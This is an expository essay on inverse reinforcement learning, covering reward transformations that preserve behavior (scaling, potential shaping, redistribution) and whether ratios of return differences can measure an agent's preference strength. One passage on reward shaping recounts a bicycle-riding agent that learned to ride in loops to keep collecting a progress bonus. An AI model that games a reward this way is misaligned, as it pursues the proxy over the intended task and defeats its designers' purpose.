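# Candidate measures of preference strength that are the same for all behaviorally equivalent reward functions

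## Reward functions and the changes to them that leave behavior the same

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each move the agent makes, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Engineers write reward functions to specify tasks. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers instead observe an agent's actions and infer a reward function that would explain them, much as economists infer a consumer's preferences from purchases.

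Inferring a reward function from behavior usually has no unique answer, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behavior, and no amount of observation can then distinguish them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the fact that there can be several reasons for doing one thing. The ambiguity is harmless to an engineer who only wants to copy the agent, since any reward function that reproduces the behavior will do. It matters much more to someone who wants to know what the agent prefers and how strongly. Preference strength is how much more an agent prefers one option to another, and its value may change depending on which of the equally well-fitting reward functions is used to calculate it. A candidate measure therefore has to give the same value for all of them. To find one, we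 first need to know how much reward functions that produce the same behavior can differ.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to that move. A sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on is a trajectory, and its return G is the discounted sum of its rewards:

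G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, each additional step of delay halves a reward's contribution to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a trajectory never ends. Tasks that end fit the same framework through terminal states, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero.

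A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Several quantities describe how well a policy does:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy.
- Q(s, a), the value of an action, is the expected return of an agent that takes a in s and follows the policy from then on.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better or worse it is to take a in s than to follow the policy there.
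- J, the policy value, is the expected return from the start of the task. If the task can start in several states, J is the average of V over them.

Q(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a, s') + γV(s') over the possible next states, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one in s. These are the Bellman equations, and they have exactly one solution for each policy.

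A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q that any policy could achieve there. The advantages of an optimal policy are never positive, since no action can improve on it. The policy ordering ranks all policies by J, including policies that randomize. It therefore identifies the best policy and also ranks every pair of inferior ones.

### A running example

A small decision process with a discount factor of 0.5 illustrates these quantities with numbers. In the start state, the agent has three actions. "Left" leads to state L, "right" leads to state M, and "gamble" leads to L or N with probability 1/2 each. These first moves give a reward of 0. Leaving L gives 20, leaving M gives 12, and leaving N gives 0, and then the episode ends.

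The reward for leaving comes one move after the start, so it is multiplied by ½. A trajectory through L has return 10, one through M has return 6, and one through N has return 0. The gamble has an expected return of ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5.

The agent makes only one real decision, and three probabilities therefore describe a policy completely. Its value is

J = 10 · p(left) + 6 · p(right) + 5 · p(gamble).

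The optimal policy always goes left. Its J is 10, and its advantages at the start are 0 for left, −4 for right and −5 for the gamble. An agent that chooses among the three uniformly at random has a J of 7, and its advantages are 3, −1 and −2. The baseline has changed, but left is still 4 better than right.

J is linear in the rewards, so the effect of many changes is easy to see. Skalse and Abate explain that the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each move is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes it. The weights depend on the policy and the environment, not on the reward function. For the policy that always goes left, the weight is 1 on the move from the start to L and ½ on the exit from L, so its value is 1 · 0 + ½ · 20 = 10.

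### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Because J is linear in the reward, this multiplies every J by that constant and leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Doubling the rewards in the example changes the exit rewards to 40, 24 and 0. Left is now worth 20, right 12 and the gamble 10.

Engineers rescale rewards for convenience. An exercise in Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* takes rewards between 0 and some maximum and multiplies them by (1 − γ) divided by that maximum. Every value then lies between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy does not change. In the running example, the factor is 0.5/20 = 0.025, and left, right and the gamble come to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.125.

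Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state and is zero at terminal states, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Over the first three moves of a trajectory the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

All the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). As the trajectory gets longer, the power of γ multiplying the final state's Φ shrinks toward zero, so in the limit only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of every trajectory that starts in s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

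Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) report in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping with Φ lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s). It lowers J by the average of Φ over the starting states, which is the same for every policy, so the ordering of policies doesn't change. The advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), don't change either, because both terms fall by Φ(s).

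In the running example, let Φ be 4 at the start, 20 at L, 12 at M and 0 at N. Going left now gives a reward of 0.5 · 20 − 4 = 6 on the first move, and leaving L gives 20 − 20 = 0. Going right gives 2 on the first move, and leaving M gives 0. The gamble gives 6 if it reaches L and −4 if it reaches N, an average of 1. All three options are worth 4 less than before, so the agent has no reason to change its behavior. But the agent now gets its reward for reaching L or M, whereas in the original it got all of it for leaving them. The ratio of left's value to right's also rises from 5/3 to 3.

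If a task has several starting states and Φ differs between them, shaping shifts the returns of trajectories from one start relative to those from another. This can change which of two trajectories with different starts has the higher return. It does not change the difference in expected return between any two policies, because the agent does not choose where it begins. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat potentials that are equal at all starting states as a separate, narrower class. The running example has a single starting state, so the two classes coincide there.

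*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) contains the classic result: positive scaling and potential shaping preserve optimal policies, and any other change may produce a suboptimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. The paper addressed a practical problem with reward shaping, in which engineers add training rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Badly chosen bonuses can produce an agent that pursues the bonus and neglects the task. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress toward a goal, and learned to ride in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly. A bonus that comes from a potential Φ removes this incentive, because an endless loop earns the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), as any other route.

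Two reward functions are equivalent here if they give the same ranking of policies or the same optimal policies. An algorithm may still learn much faster from one than from the other, and shaping is useful because it can change this speed.

### Changes that depend on the environment

If the environment is known and fixed, the rewards can vary in more ways. Successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose the gamble's first move gives a reward of +6 when it leads to L and −6 when it leads to N. Its expected reward is still 0. Winning the gamble now gives a return of 16 and losing gives −6, so the gamble is still worth (16 − 6)/2 = 5. Q depends only on the expected reward of each action, so every Q stays the same, and therefore so do every J and every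 advantage. Rewards for moves that cannot happen, such as going left and arriving in N, can take any value.

This equivalence holds only for the given transition probabilities. Suppose the gamble leads to L nine times in ten. Under the original rewards it is worth 9, and the agent still goes left for 10. Under the redistributed rewards it is worth 0.9 · 16 − 0.1 · 6 = 13.8, and the agent gambles. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function that depends on the next state can always be replaced by its average for each state and action, but the replacement is equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that wherever the probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that leaves expected rewards unchanged in the first can give the actions any expected rewards in the second.

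Optimality-preserving transformations are the widest of the four classes, and they protect only the set of optimal policies. A new reward function R₂ belongs to the class if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward function. The condition makes Ψ the optimal value function for R₂. In each state the best available action achieves Ψ(s), and only the formerly optimal actions achieve it, so they are optimal again. The values of all the other actions are free, provided they stay below Ψ(s).

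In the example, cutting the payment for leaving M from 12 to 2 lowers the value of right to 1. Left is still best at 10, so the optimal policy doesn't change, but the gamble, worth 5, now ranks above right. Scaling, shaping and redistribution also leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they preserve much more than that.

This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues, whose result concerns changes that preserve optimal behavior without further assumptions about the environment. Cutting M's reward preserves it only in this environment. If left led to N, the original agent would choose right, worth 6, over the gamble, worth 5, while the altered agent would gamble. For a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation connects them.

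The effects on the running example are these, with each option's value measured at the start:

| Reward function | Left | Right | Gamble | Left minus right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Doubled | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Shaped, with Φ(start) = 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Redistributed on the gamble | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Payment for leaving M cut to 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The first four reward functions rank all policies alike. The last agrees with them only about which policy is best.

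### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number c to every reward looks like the most innocent change of all. In a task that never ends, it is. Every trajectory gains c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), and no policy gains on any other. The change is in fact a case of potential shaping. Set Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and the added reward for each move is

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

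Therefore, if every move gives a reward of exactly c, all policies have the same value. Skalse and Abate call such a reward function trivial.

The argument breaks down when episodes can end at different times. The agent receives nothing after the end, and the definition of shaping requires Φ to be zero at terminal states, so the constant potential is not available. An episode of n moves gains only

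c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

an amount that depends on n. As γ approaches 1 it approaches n · c. A positive constant then favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes. If the constant is large enough, an agent that was supposed to escape from a maze will do better by staying inside it.

In the running example, every episode lasts two moves, so adding a constant c to every reward raises each return by 1.5c and changes no choice. This is no longer true if the agent has a fourth option at the start, "quit," which gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode at once. With the original rewards, the agent goes left, for a return of 10 instead of 9. If every reward is reduced by 4, going left gives −4 on the first move and 16 on the second, for a return of −4 + 8 = 4. Quitting gives 5, so the agent quits. In general, going left returns 10 + 1.5c and quitting returns 9 + c, so the agent quits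 when c is below −2.

Potential shaping can restore the original behavior. For c = −4, let Φ be 8 in every state except the terminal one, where it is 0. Shaping then adds −4 to the reward for each ordinary move and −8 to the reward for the move that ends the episode. The −8 is the discounted total of adding −4 on that move and on every move after it, as if the episode continued forever. Left is now worth −4 + 0.5 · 12 = 2 and quitting is worth 9 − 8 = 1, so the agent goes left again.

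In ordinary utility theory, adding a constant to the utility of every outcome never changes preferences. Returns correspond to utilities here, so adding a constant to every return never changes behavior. But adding a constant to every reward leaves behavior the same only when it adds the same amount to every return.

### Grouping reward functions by behavior

Some of the examples so far preserved the whole policy ordering and others only the best policy, so "behaviorally equivalent" means little until we specify which behavior must stay the same. Skalse and colleagues make the idea exact with an invariance partition. Let f be any rule that takes a reward function and returns some object, such as the set of optimal policies or the policy ordering. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The invariance partition of f is the division of all possible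 reward functions into these classes.

If f describes the data an observer can collect, each class of the partition contains reward functions that the observer could never tell apart, even with unlimited data. If f describes what someone wants to compute, each class contains reward functions that would all work equally well. The data suffice for the computation when every class of the data's partition lies inside a single class of the computation's partition.

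The optimal policies are those at the top of the policy ordering, so reward functions that agree on the ordering also agree on the optimal policies. Reward functions can share optimal policies but differ on the ordering, as the reward function with the reduced reward for M shows. An agent's behavior can also reveal more than the ordering. If its choices are noisy, with mistakes that lose more reward being rarer, and the amount of noise per unit of reward is fixed, then doubling the rewards changes its behavior even though the ordering stays the same.

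Most of what follows relies on the rule that any quantity computed from a piece of behavior alone has all of that behavior's invariances. Suppose that g can be computed from f alone, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h. Then any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g, whatever h is.

If two reward functions yield the same behavior but different values of a proposed measure, no method can recover the measure from that behavior. The difference in value between left and right fails this test. It is 4 under the original rewards and 8 under the doubled ones, but both reward functions order all policies the same way, so nobody can compute the difference from the policy ordering.

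The test can also show that one kind of behavior carries information that another lacks. For example, an agent's ranking of single trajectories does not determine how it will treat a gamble between them. The original returns of 10, 6 and 0 put L first, M second and N last. If the reward for leaving M drops from 12 to 8, the returns become 10, 4 and 0, and the order stays the same. But the gamble is still worth 5, so it ranked below right before the change and ranks above it afterward. The two reward functions therefore give the same ranking of trajectories but different policy orderings.

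A quantity can pass the test of being the same for every reward function in a class and still describe only which option the agent would choose. "Left comes first" is invariant under all four transformations, but it contains no information about strength. The rewards of 10 and 6 and the gap of 4 between them don't measure strength either, because they can change while the agent ranks every policy the same way. Doubling the rewards turns these numbers into 20, 12 and 8, and a larger factor would turn the gap into four million.

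## What a measure of preference strength would have to do

Before trying other candidates, we need to know what a good measure of preference strength should tell us. In the running example, where the trajectories through L, M and N have returns of 10, 6 and 0, an observer could ask:

- Does the agent prefer L to M?
- Does it prefer L to M more strongly than it prefers M to N, and how many times more strongly?
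- Does it prefer L to M more strongly than another agent does?

A ranking of the options is enough to answer the question about L and M alone. Comparing two of one agent's preferences also requires comparing the sizes of the steps between options. Comparing two agents requires a shared unit, which a scale built for one agent at a time does not provide.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how little a ranking reveals about the size of the steps between options. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk fits the utilities 3, 2 and 1, but fits 100, 0 and −8 equally well. The two steps are equal in the first set, while in the second the step from coffee to tea is more than twelve times the step from milk to coffee. We can set tea at 1 and coffee at 0 by convention, just as we set the freezing point of water at 0, but some fact about the person then has to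 determine whether milk is at −1 or −7. Ordinalist economists in the early twentieth century held that choices provide no such fact, and that utility is therefore only a ranking.

### Measuring by comparing differences

In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) add a second relation to the ordinary preference ranking. It holds among four options x, y, z and w when the difference in preference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w. This relation compares only the sizes of the differences, while the ranking gives their direction.

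Eleven axioms govern the ranking and the four-place relation. These do most of the work:

- The agent can compare any two differences, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Between any two options there is a midpoint, an option equally far from both.
- Adjacent differences add. Suppose y lies between x and z, and w lies between u and v. If x to y is no greater than u to w, and y to z is no greater than w to v, then x to z is no greater than u to v.
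- No difference is infinitely larger than another. However small a nonzero difference is, a finite number of steps no larger than it will cover any other difference. This is the Archimedean axiom.

These axioms let us build a scale much as one marks a ruler. We pick two options that the agent does not rank equally and label them 0 and 1. Their midpoint gets ½, the midpoints of the two halves get ¼ and ¾, and so on. Any other option between 0 and 1 falls between two neighboring marks, and finer marks narrow its position to a single number. To number options outside the interval, we lay copies of it end to end. The addition axiom ensures that the lengths of these pieces sum correctly, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that a finite number of copies is enough.

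The result is a function φ that gives higher numbers to preferred options and satisfies

|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |φ(z) − φ(w)|

exactly when the difference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w. Suppes and Winet prove that any other function with these properties has the form αφ + β, where α is positive. Only the unit and the zero are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are not arbitrary, since β cancels in each difference and α cancels in the ratio. If φ gives L, M and N the values 10, 6 and 0, then the step from M to L is 4/6, or two thirds, of the step from N to M, and it stays two thirds on every permitted scale.

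The midpoint axiom requires infinitely many options unless the agent is indifferent among all of them. Suppose there are only L, M and N, and we know only that the step from M to L is smaller than the step from N to M. If we set N to 0 and L to 1, M could be anywhere between ½ and 1. To determine that M is 0.6, we would need more options to compare it with. Suppes and Winet acknowledge the same limit in their example of six household appliances, and expect a longer list to come closer to satisfying the axioms.

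The theorem assumes that comparisons of differences are available. Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, argues that theories of this type are generally not meant to describe measurement procedures, but Suppes and Winet do suggest several. In one, an experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, and lets her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She should choose the first trade if the waffle iron improves on the toaster by at least as much as the blender improves on the waxer. This works only if the value of each appliance is independent of the others. If owning a toaster made a blender more useful, her choice would no longer depend only on the two differences.

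Another procedure uses money. A person prefers x to y at least as strongly as u to v if she would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u. Payments must rise with the utility difference but need not be proportional to it, so they rank the differences without measuring their size. Suppes and Winet also think it is acceptable to simply ask people, at least in fields such as welfare economics.

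The procedure closest to reinforcement learning uses gambles. Take an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. One gamble gives x if the event happens and w if it doesn't; the other gives z if it happens and y if it doesn't. An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers the second gamble when

φ(x) + φ(w) < φ(z) + φ(y),

which is the same as φ(x) − φ(y) < φ(z) − φ(w). In the running example, let x be L and w be N, and let both y and z be M. The choice is then between an even gamble on L and N, worth 5, and M for certain, worth 6. The agent takes M, so the step from M to L is smaller than the step from N to M. Economists dispute whether such choices reveal strength of preference alone or also a taste for risk.

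### Comparing differences without a scale

A ranking alone determines some comparisons of preference strength. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, points out that if an agent prefers a to b and b to c, then the difference between a and c is at least as large as the difference between a and b, whatever numbers represent the ranking, because the first difference includes the second. If differences are signed, a step up is also always larger than a step down.

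A ranking leaves open how consecutive steps compare and how overlapping steps compare. Baccelli finds that exactly a third of the 24 possible strict rankings of four options a, b, c and d leave open the comparison between a over b and c over d. In the running example, the ranking implies that L over N is a bigger step than L over M, but it does not determine whether L over M is bigger than M over N. L over M is the smaller step if the returns of L, M and N are 10, 6 and 0, and the larger step if they are 10, 4 and 0.

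Baccelli's main result is that the comparisons of differences that a ranking does determine satisfy the standard conditions for difference measurement, including a version of the addition axiom, except for completeness, because they do not cover every pair of differences. The economist Paul Samuelson had complained in 1938 that the addition condition was an arbitrary restriction on preferences. Baccelli replies that the condition already holds at the ordinal level, and that the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility is completeness.

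The missing comparisons are the ones most important for building a scale. A scale needs a unit that can be laid end to end, but we can't get one from a ranking, because two consecutive steps can never be inferred to be equal from a ranking unless both are zero. The comparisons that do follow from a ranking only restate it. For example, anyone who knows the order L, M, N can derive "L over N is a bigger step than L over M" without learning anything else about the agent.

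Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, fills in the missing comparisons without requiring preference strengths to add. He objects that a cardinal scale implies someone can prefer a to b exactly r times as much as c to d, as if people could perceive their preferences as precisely as a thermometer measures temperature. He gives each pair of options a number s(a, b), which is higher for stronger preferences, with s(b, a) = −s(a, b). When the agent prefers a to b and b to c, s(a, c) must be at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c), but it need not equal their sum. Only the order of the numbers matters, apart from the sign convention.

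One of his examples has four options, ranked a, b, c, d, with these strengths:

| Preference | Strength |
|---|---:|
| a over d | 6 |
| b over d | 5 |
| a over c | 4 |
| a over b | 3 |
| b over c | 2 |
| c over d | 1 |

No utility function fits this order. One that did would have to make the step from b to a larger than the step from c to b, and the step from c to b larger than the step from d to c. Adding adjacent steps would then make the gap between a and c larger than the gap between b and d, but in the table it is smaller.

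Gerasimou considers such an ordering perfectly reasonable, and it agrees with every comparison that the ranking alone determines. Baccelli is right that addition holds among those comparisons, but it need not hold once someone specifies the remaining ones.

The axioms behind Gerasimou's model needed some correction after publication, but the corrections don't allow preference intensities to be added. Banerjee (2022), in *Simple preference intensity comparisons (vol 192, 105199, 2021)*, found an ordering that the model can represent but that violates the stated axioms, and proved a corrected theorem. Gerasimou (2022), in a note with the same title, replied that his original theorem holds after two minor changes to its definitions.

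For an agent like the one in Gerasimou's table, we can say that one preference is stronger than another, but not that it is twice as strong. Return differences can never produce this pattern, because they always add, as in (10 − 6) + (6 − 0) = 10 − 0. Anyone who describes an agent with a reward function therefore assumes that its preference strengths add.

### When a numerical statement is meaningful

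*Basic Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard rule that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. Today's reading is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so the statement "1.10 times as hot" is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the highs on three consecutive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

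A change to a reward function is permitted if it leaves the chosen kind of behavior the same. The statement "Left is worth 5/3 as much as right" breaks the rule because potential shaping changed the ratio from 5/3 to 3. The statement "The step from M to L is two thirds of the step from N to M" stays true under both scaling and shaping.

Passing the rule does not show that a statement describes anything real about the agent. The chapter allows that the rule may be necessary but not sufficient. It is also easy to satisfy. Dzhafarov's *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis* shows that any unambiguous statement that fails the rule can be rewritten as an equivalent one that passes, by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale.

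The ratio of today's temperature to yesterday's can easily be made the same in every scale by measuring both from a fixed temperature, such as zero degrees Fahrenheit. Let c be that temperature in whatever scale is in use. In Fahrenheit, c is 0 and the ratio (today − c)/(yesterday − c) is 1.10. In Celsius, c is about −17.8 and the ratio is 61.1/55.6, which is again 1.10. But the ratio still depends on the choice of zero degrees Fahrenheit as the starting point, and nothing about the weather favors that choice.

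The same repair works on the ratio of left to right. Measured from N, left is worth 10 − 0 and right is worth 6 − 0, a ratio of 5/3. After shaping, the returns through L, M and N are 6, 2 and −4, and the ratio is (6 + 4)/(2 + 4), which is still 5/3. This ratio is a valid comparison of the three trajectories, but it doesn't mean that the agent values left 5/3 times as much as right, since nothing in the agent's behavior makes N the point of zero value.

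Even when the choice of unit and zero does no harm, a measure of preference strength still depends on another convention. *Basic Measurement Theory* explains that, for comparisons based on how often people choose one thing over another, if φ represents the comparisons through differences, then e raised to the power φ represents the same comparisons through ratios, and there is no intrinsic reason to prefer either. Calling one preference "two thirds as strong" as another therefore assumes that we combine steps by adding them. This convention is natural, and we already add rewards, but the comparisons themselves don't require it.

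### What "strength" has meant

A scale also needs a property to measure. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that philosophers and ordinary speakers use "strong desire" for several different properties, none of which is the essential one.

One is motivational pull, a desire's power to produce attempts to satisfy it. This is the property closest to behavior, but behavior does not always reveal it, because a desire with considerable pull may never lead to action if a stronger desire always overrides it. Some desires, such as a mathematician's wish that a theorem be true, may involve no motivation to do anything.

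The strength of a desire is different from how intensely it is felt. Burdman describes a psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient but wants more strongly to do the right thing and keep her career, even though the attraction may well feel more vivid. His own desire to see his daughter again is among his strongest, yet he hardly feels it while he writes a paper, because he is confident that he will see her. Beliefs also change how intense a desire feels. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon.

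Other accounts identify strength with valuation. On the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire, to desire something is to treat it as a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning that representing it contributes to brain signals that drive learning. The stronger the desire, the larger the reward. Burdman accepts this as only one dimension of strength. If it is the relevant one, a measure that is the same for all behaviorally equivalent reward functions could miss differences in strength, since shaping changes the size and timing of rewards.

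Burdman adds two properties that show up only over time. Persistence is how well a desire survives things that might undermine it. Professional athletes, for example, keep wanting to compete despite strict diets, long training and constant pressure. Recurrence is how often a desire comes back. Cravings in addiction need not be irresistible on any one occasion, but they return so often that it is hard to resist them all.

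Persistence is different from resistance to being outweighed, which is how much better a rival option must become before the agent switches to it. A desire can still exist when a rival outweighs it. In the running example, the agent goes left until the payment for leaving M rises from 12 to 20, which raises the return from going right by 4. Return differences describe this resistance, but they contain no information about how anything feels, how long the preference will last or how often it comes to mind. A measure that works for trade-offs could therefore fail for every other dimension on Burdman's list.

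Even for trade-offs, a choice may not reflect the agent's preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes an agent's disposition to choose one thing over another from how it ranks the two given its current beliefs and desires. Someone who takes an apple because the banana looks like wax may still prefer real bananas, and someone who is indifferent may pick at random. Offering a choice can also change what the agent believes, and therefore the ranking that the choice was meant to reveal.

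### Five tests

A candidate measure of preference strength can meet some of these requirements and not others.

1. **Invariance.** The measure has the same value for every reward function that yields the specified behavior. The ratio of left's return to right's fails this test.

2. **Consistent addition of adjacent differences.** In a fixed unit, the strength of L over M plus the strength of M over N equals the strength of L over N. Invariance does not guarantee this. Divide each difference by the full range of 10 and square the result: the two steps come to 0.16 and 0.36, but L over N comes to 1. Neither scaling nor shaping changes these numbers, and they put the three differences in the right order, so they would serve for a ranking of the kind Gerasimou describes. They cannot support claims about how many times stronger one preference is than another.

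3. **Dependence on the agent's attitude, not on the menu or the physics.** If we divide the gap between L and M by the range of available returns, we get 0.4. Adding an option with a return of −90 widens the range to 100 and cuts the result to 0.04, though the agent's attitude to L and M is the same as before. The environment can interfere as well. If left began to lead to N half the time, its value would fall from 10 to 5, with no change in how much the agent wants L.

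4. **More than which option the agent chooses.** At a minimum, the measure must distinguish agents that rank the same options in the same order. The comparisons that Baccelli derives from a ranking cannot do this, but a ratio of differences can: it is 2/3 for returns of 10, 6 and 0, and 3/2 for returns of 10, 4 and 0. A stricter version of the test asks for more than a summary of all the agent's choices, gambles included. Any measure computed entirely from those choices will have difficulty with it.

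5. **Comparability between agents.** Equal values for two agents must mean that their preferences are equally strong. Gerasimou can put all agents with strict intensity rankings on the same range of whole numbers, but to read equal numbers as equal strength he has to assume that the agents' rankings deserve equal weight. Nothing in either agent's own comparisons supports or contradicts that assumption.

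## Ratios of return differences between trajectories

The gap of 4 between left and right can't measure preference strength, because doubling the rewards turns it into 8. But doubling the rewards also doubles every other gap between returns, so we can try dividing one gap by another. For four trajectories with returns G₁, G₂, G₃ and G₄, the candidate measure is

(G₁ − G₂)/(G₃ − G₄),

where G₃ and G₄ must differ.

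The running example has four possible trajectories. The agent can go left (return 10), go right (return 6), gamble and win, reaching L (return 10), or gamble and lose, reaching N (return 0). The difference in return between going left and going right, divided by the difference between going right and losing the gamble, is (10 − 6)/(6 − 0), or 2/3.

### Why the ratio survives scaling and shaping

Over the first n moves of a trajectory, the intermediate terms of potential shaping cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first of these terms vanishes as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. If we multiply all rewards by c and then apply shaping, the return of a whole trajectory therefore becomes

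G' = cG − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the returns of two trajectories that start in s₀, so the difference between their returns is c(G₁ − G₂). Dividing by another such difference removes the scale factor c.

To check this, let Φ be 2 at the start, 8 at L and 0 everywhere else. Going left now gives 0.5 · 8 − 2 = 2 on the first move and 20 − 8 = 12 on the second, for a return of 2 + 6 = 8. Going right gives −2 and then 12, for a return of 4. Losing the gamble gives −2 and then 0, for a return of −2. The differences between successive returns are still 4 and 6, so their ratio is still 2/3.

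The ratio also does well on other tests for a measure of strength. Adjacent steps add up, so if the step from N to M is the unit and the step from M to L is 2/3, the step from N to L is 5/3. Adding a very bad option or changing the transition probabilities doesn't change the ratio, because neither affects the returns of the three trajectories.

The ratio depends on the reference step in the denominator. If the ratio fell from 2/3 to 1/3, the agent might now care half as much about L over M, or twice as much about M over N, and the ratio alone can't show which.

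### Trajectories that the ratio cannot compare

The derivation requires the two trajectories in each difference to have the same start. Suppose the task can also begin in another state, B, from which the only trajectory has a return of 3. If the numerator is left minus B's trajectory and the denominator is B's trajectory minus the losing gamble, the ratio is (10 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 7/3. Shaping with a potential of 2 at the original start and 0 everywhere else lowers the returns from the original start to 8 and −2 but leaves B's trajectory at 3, so the ratio becomes 5/5 = 1. The agent's choices stay the same, since it doesn't choose where it begins. The numerator and denominator can still use different starts from each other, because shaping doesn't change the difference between two trajectories with the same start.

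Fragments of trajectories are harder to compare, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. In the original example, the first move gives a reward of 0 whether it leads to L, M or N. After the shaping with Φ(start) = 2 and Φ(L) = 8, it gives 2, −2 and −2. The difference between moving to L and moving to M changes from 0 to 4, so shaping does not preserve any ratio that includes it. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the difference between two fragments only if they have the same start, the same end and the same length.

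*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) compares fragments with different ends by their bootstrapped returns, which add the value of the fragment's final state to the reward collected so far. In the example, with discounting, the first moves to L, M and N have bootstrapped returns of 10, 6 and 0 under the original rewards and 8, 4 and −2 under the shaped ones, the same as the full returns. The paper proves that a complete set of such comparisons determines the reward function up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. However, these comparisons also depend on what the agent expects to happen after the fragment ends, so they no longer describe its goals alone.

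The ratio also does not show the direction of preference. If we multiply every reward by −1, left, right and the losing gamble have returns of −10, −6 and 0, and the ratio is (−4)/(−6), still 2/3. An agent that likes N best and L least therefore has the same ratios as the original agent. Knowing one more fact, such as that the agent prefers L to N, is enough to recover the direction.

### What a ranking of trajectories leaves open

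The ratio is the same for all reward functions related by scaling and shaping, but we still need to know which kinds of behavior determine it. The simplest candidate is a ranking of trajectories in which the agent never makes a mistake and never considers a gamble. (If the agent does make mistakes, how often it makes them can carry information about the size of the differences.)

In the running example, such a ranking puts L first, M second and N last, which barely constrains the ratio. If we keep the return for L at 10 and for N at 0, the return m of the trajectory through M can be any number between them, and the ratio is (10 − m)/m. This is 999 when m is 0.01 and about 0.001 when m is 9.99.

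Skalse and colleagues prove that the ranking of whole trajectories stays the same under positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting states, and any change to the rewards for moves the agent can never reach. The theorem doesn't rule out other changes that preserve the ranking, and the example allows some, since we can move m.

Their result for fragments sets limits in both directions. Scaling always preserves the ranking of fragments. Apart from changes to impossible moves, any change that preserves the ranking must keep the individual rewards in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero. A single move is itself a fragment, and we can compare it with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. How much more the ranking determines depends on the environment:

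- Suppose the agent receives one positive reward and then nothing forever. The reward can be any positive number without changing the ranking.
- Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once gives the same return as taking the first action twice in a row. The ranking includes this tie, and only rewards in the proportion 1 to 1 + γ produce it.

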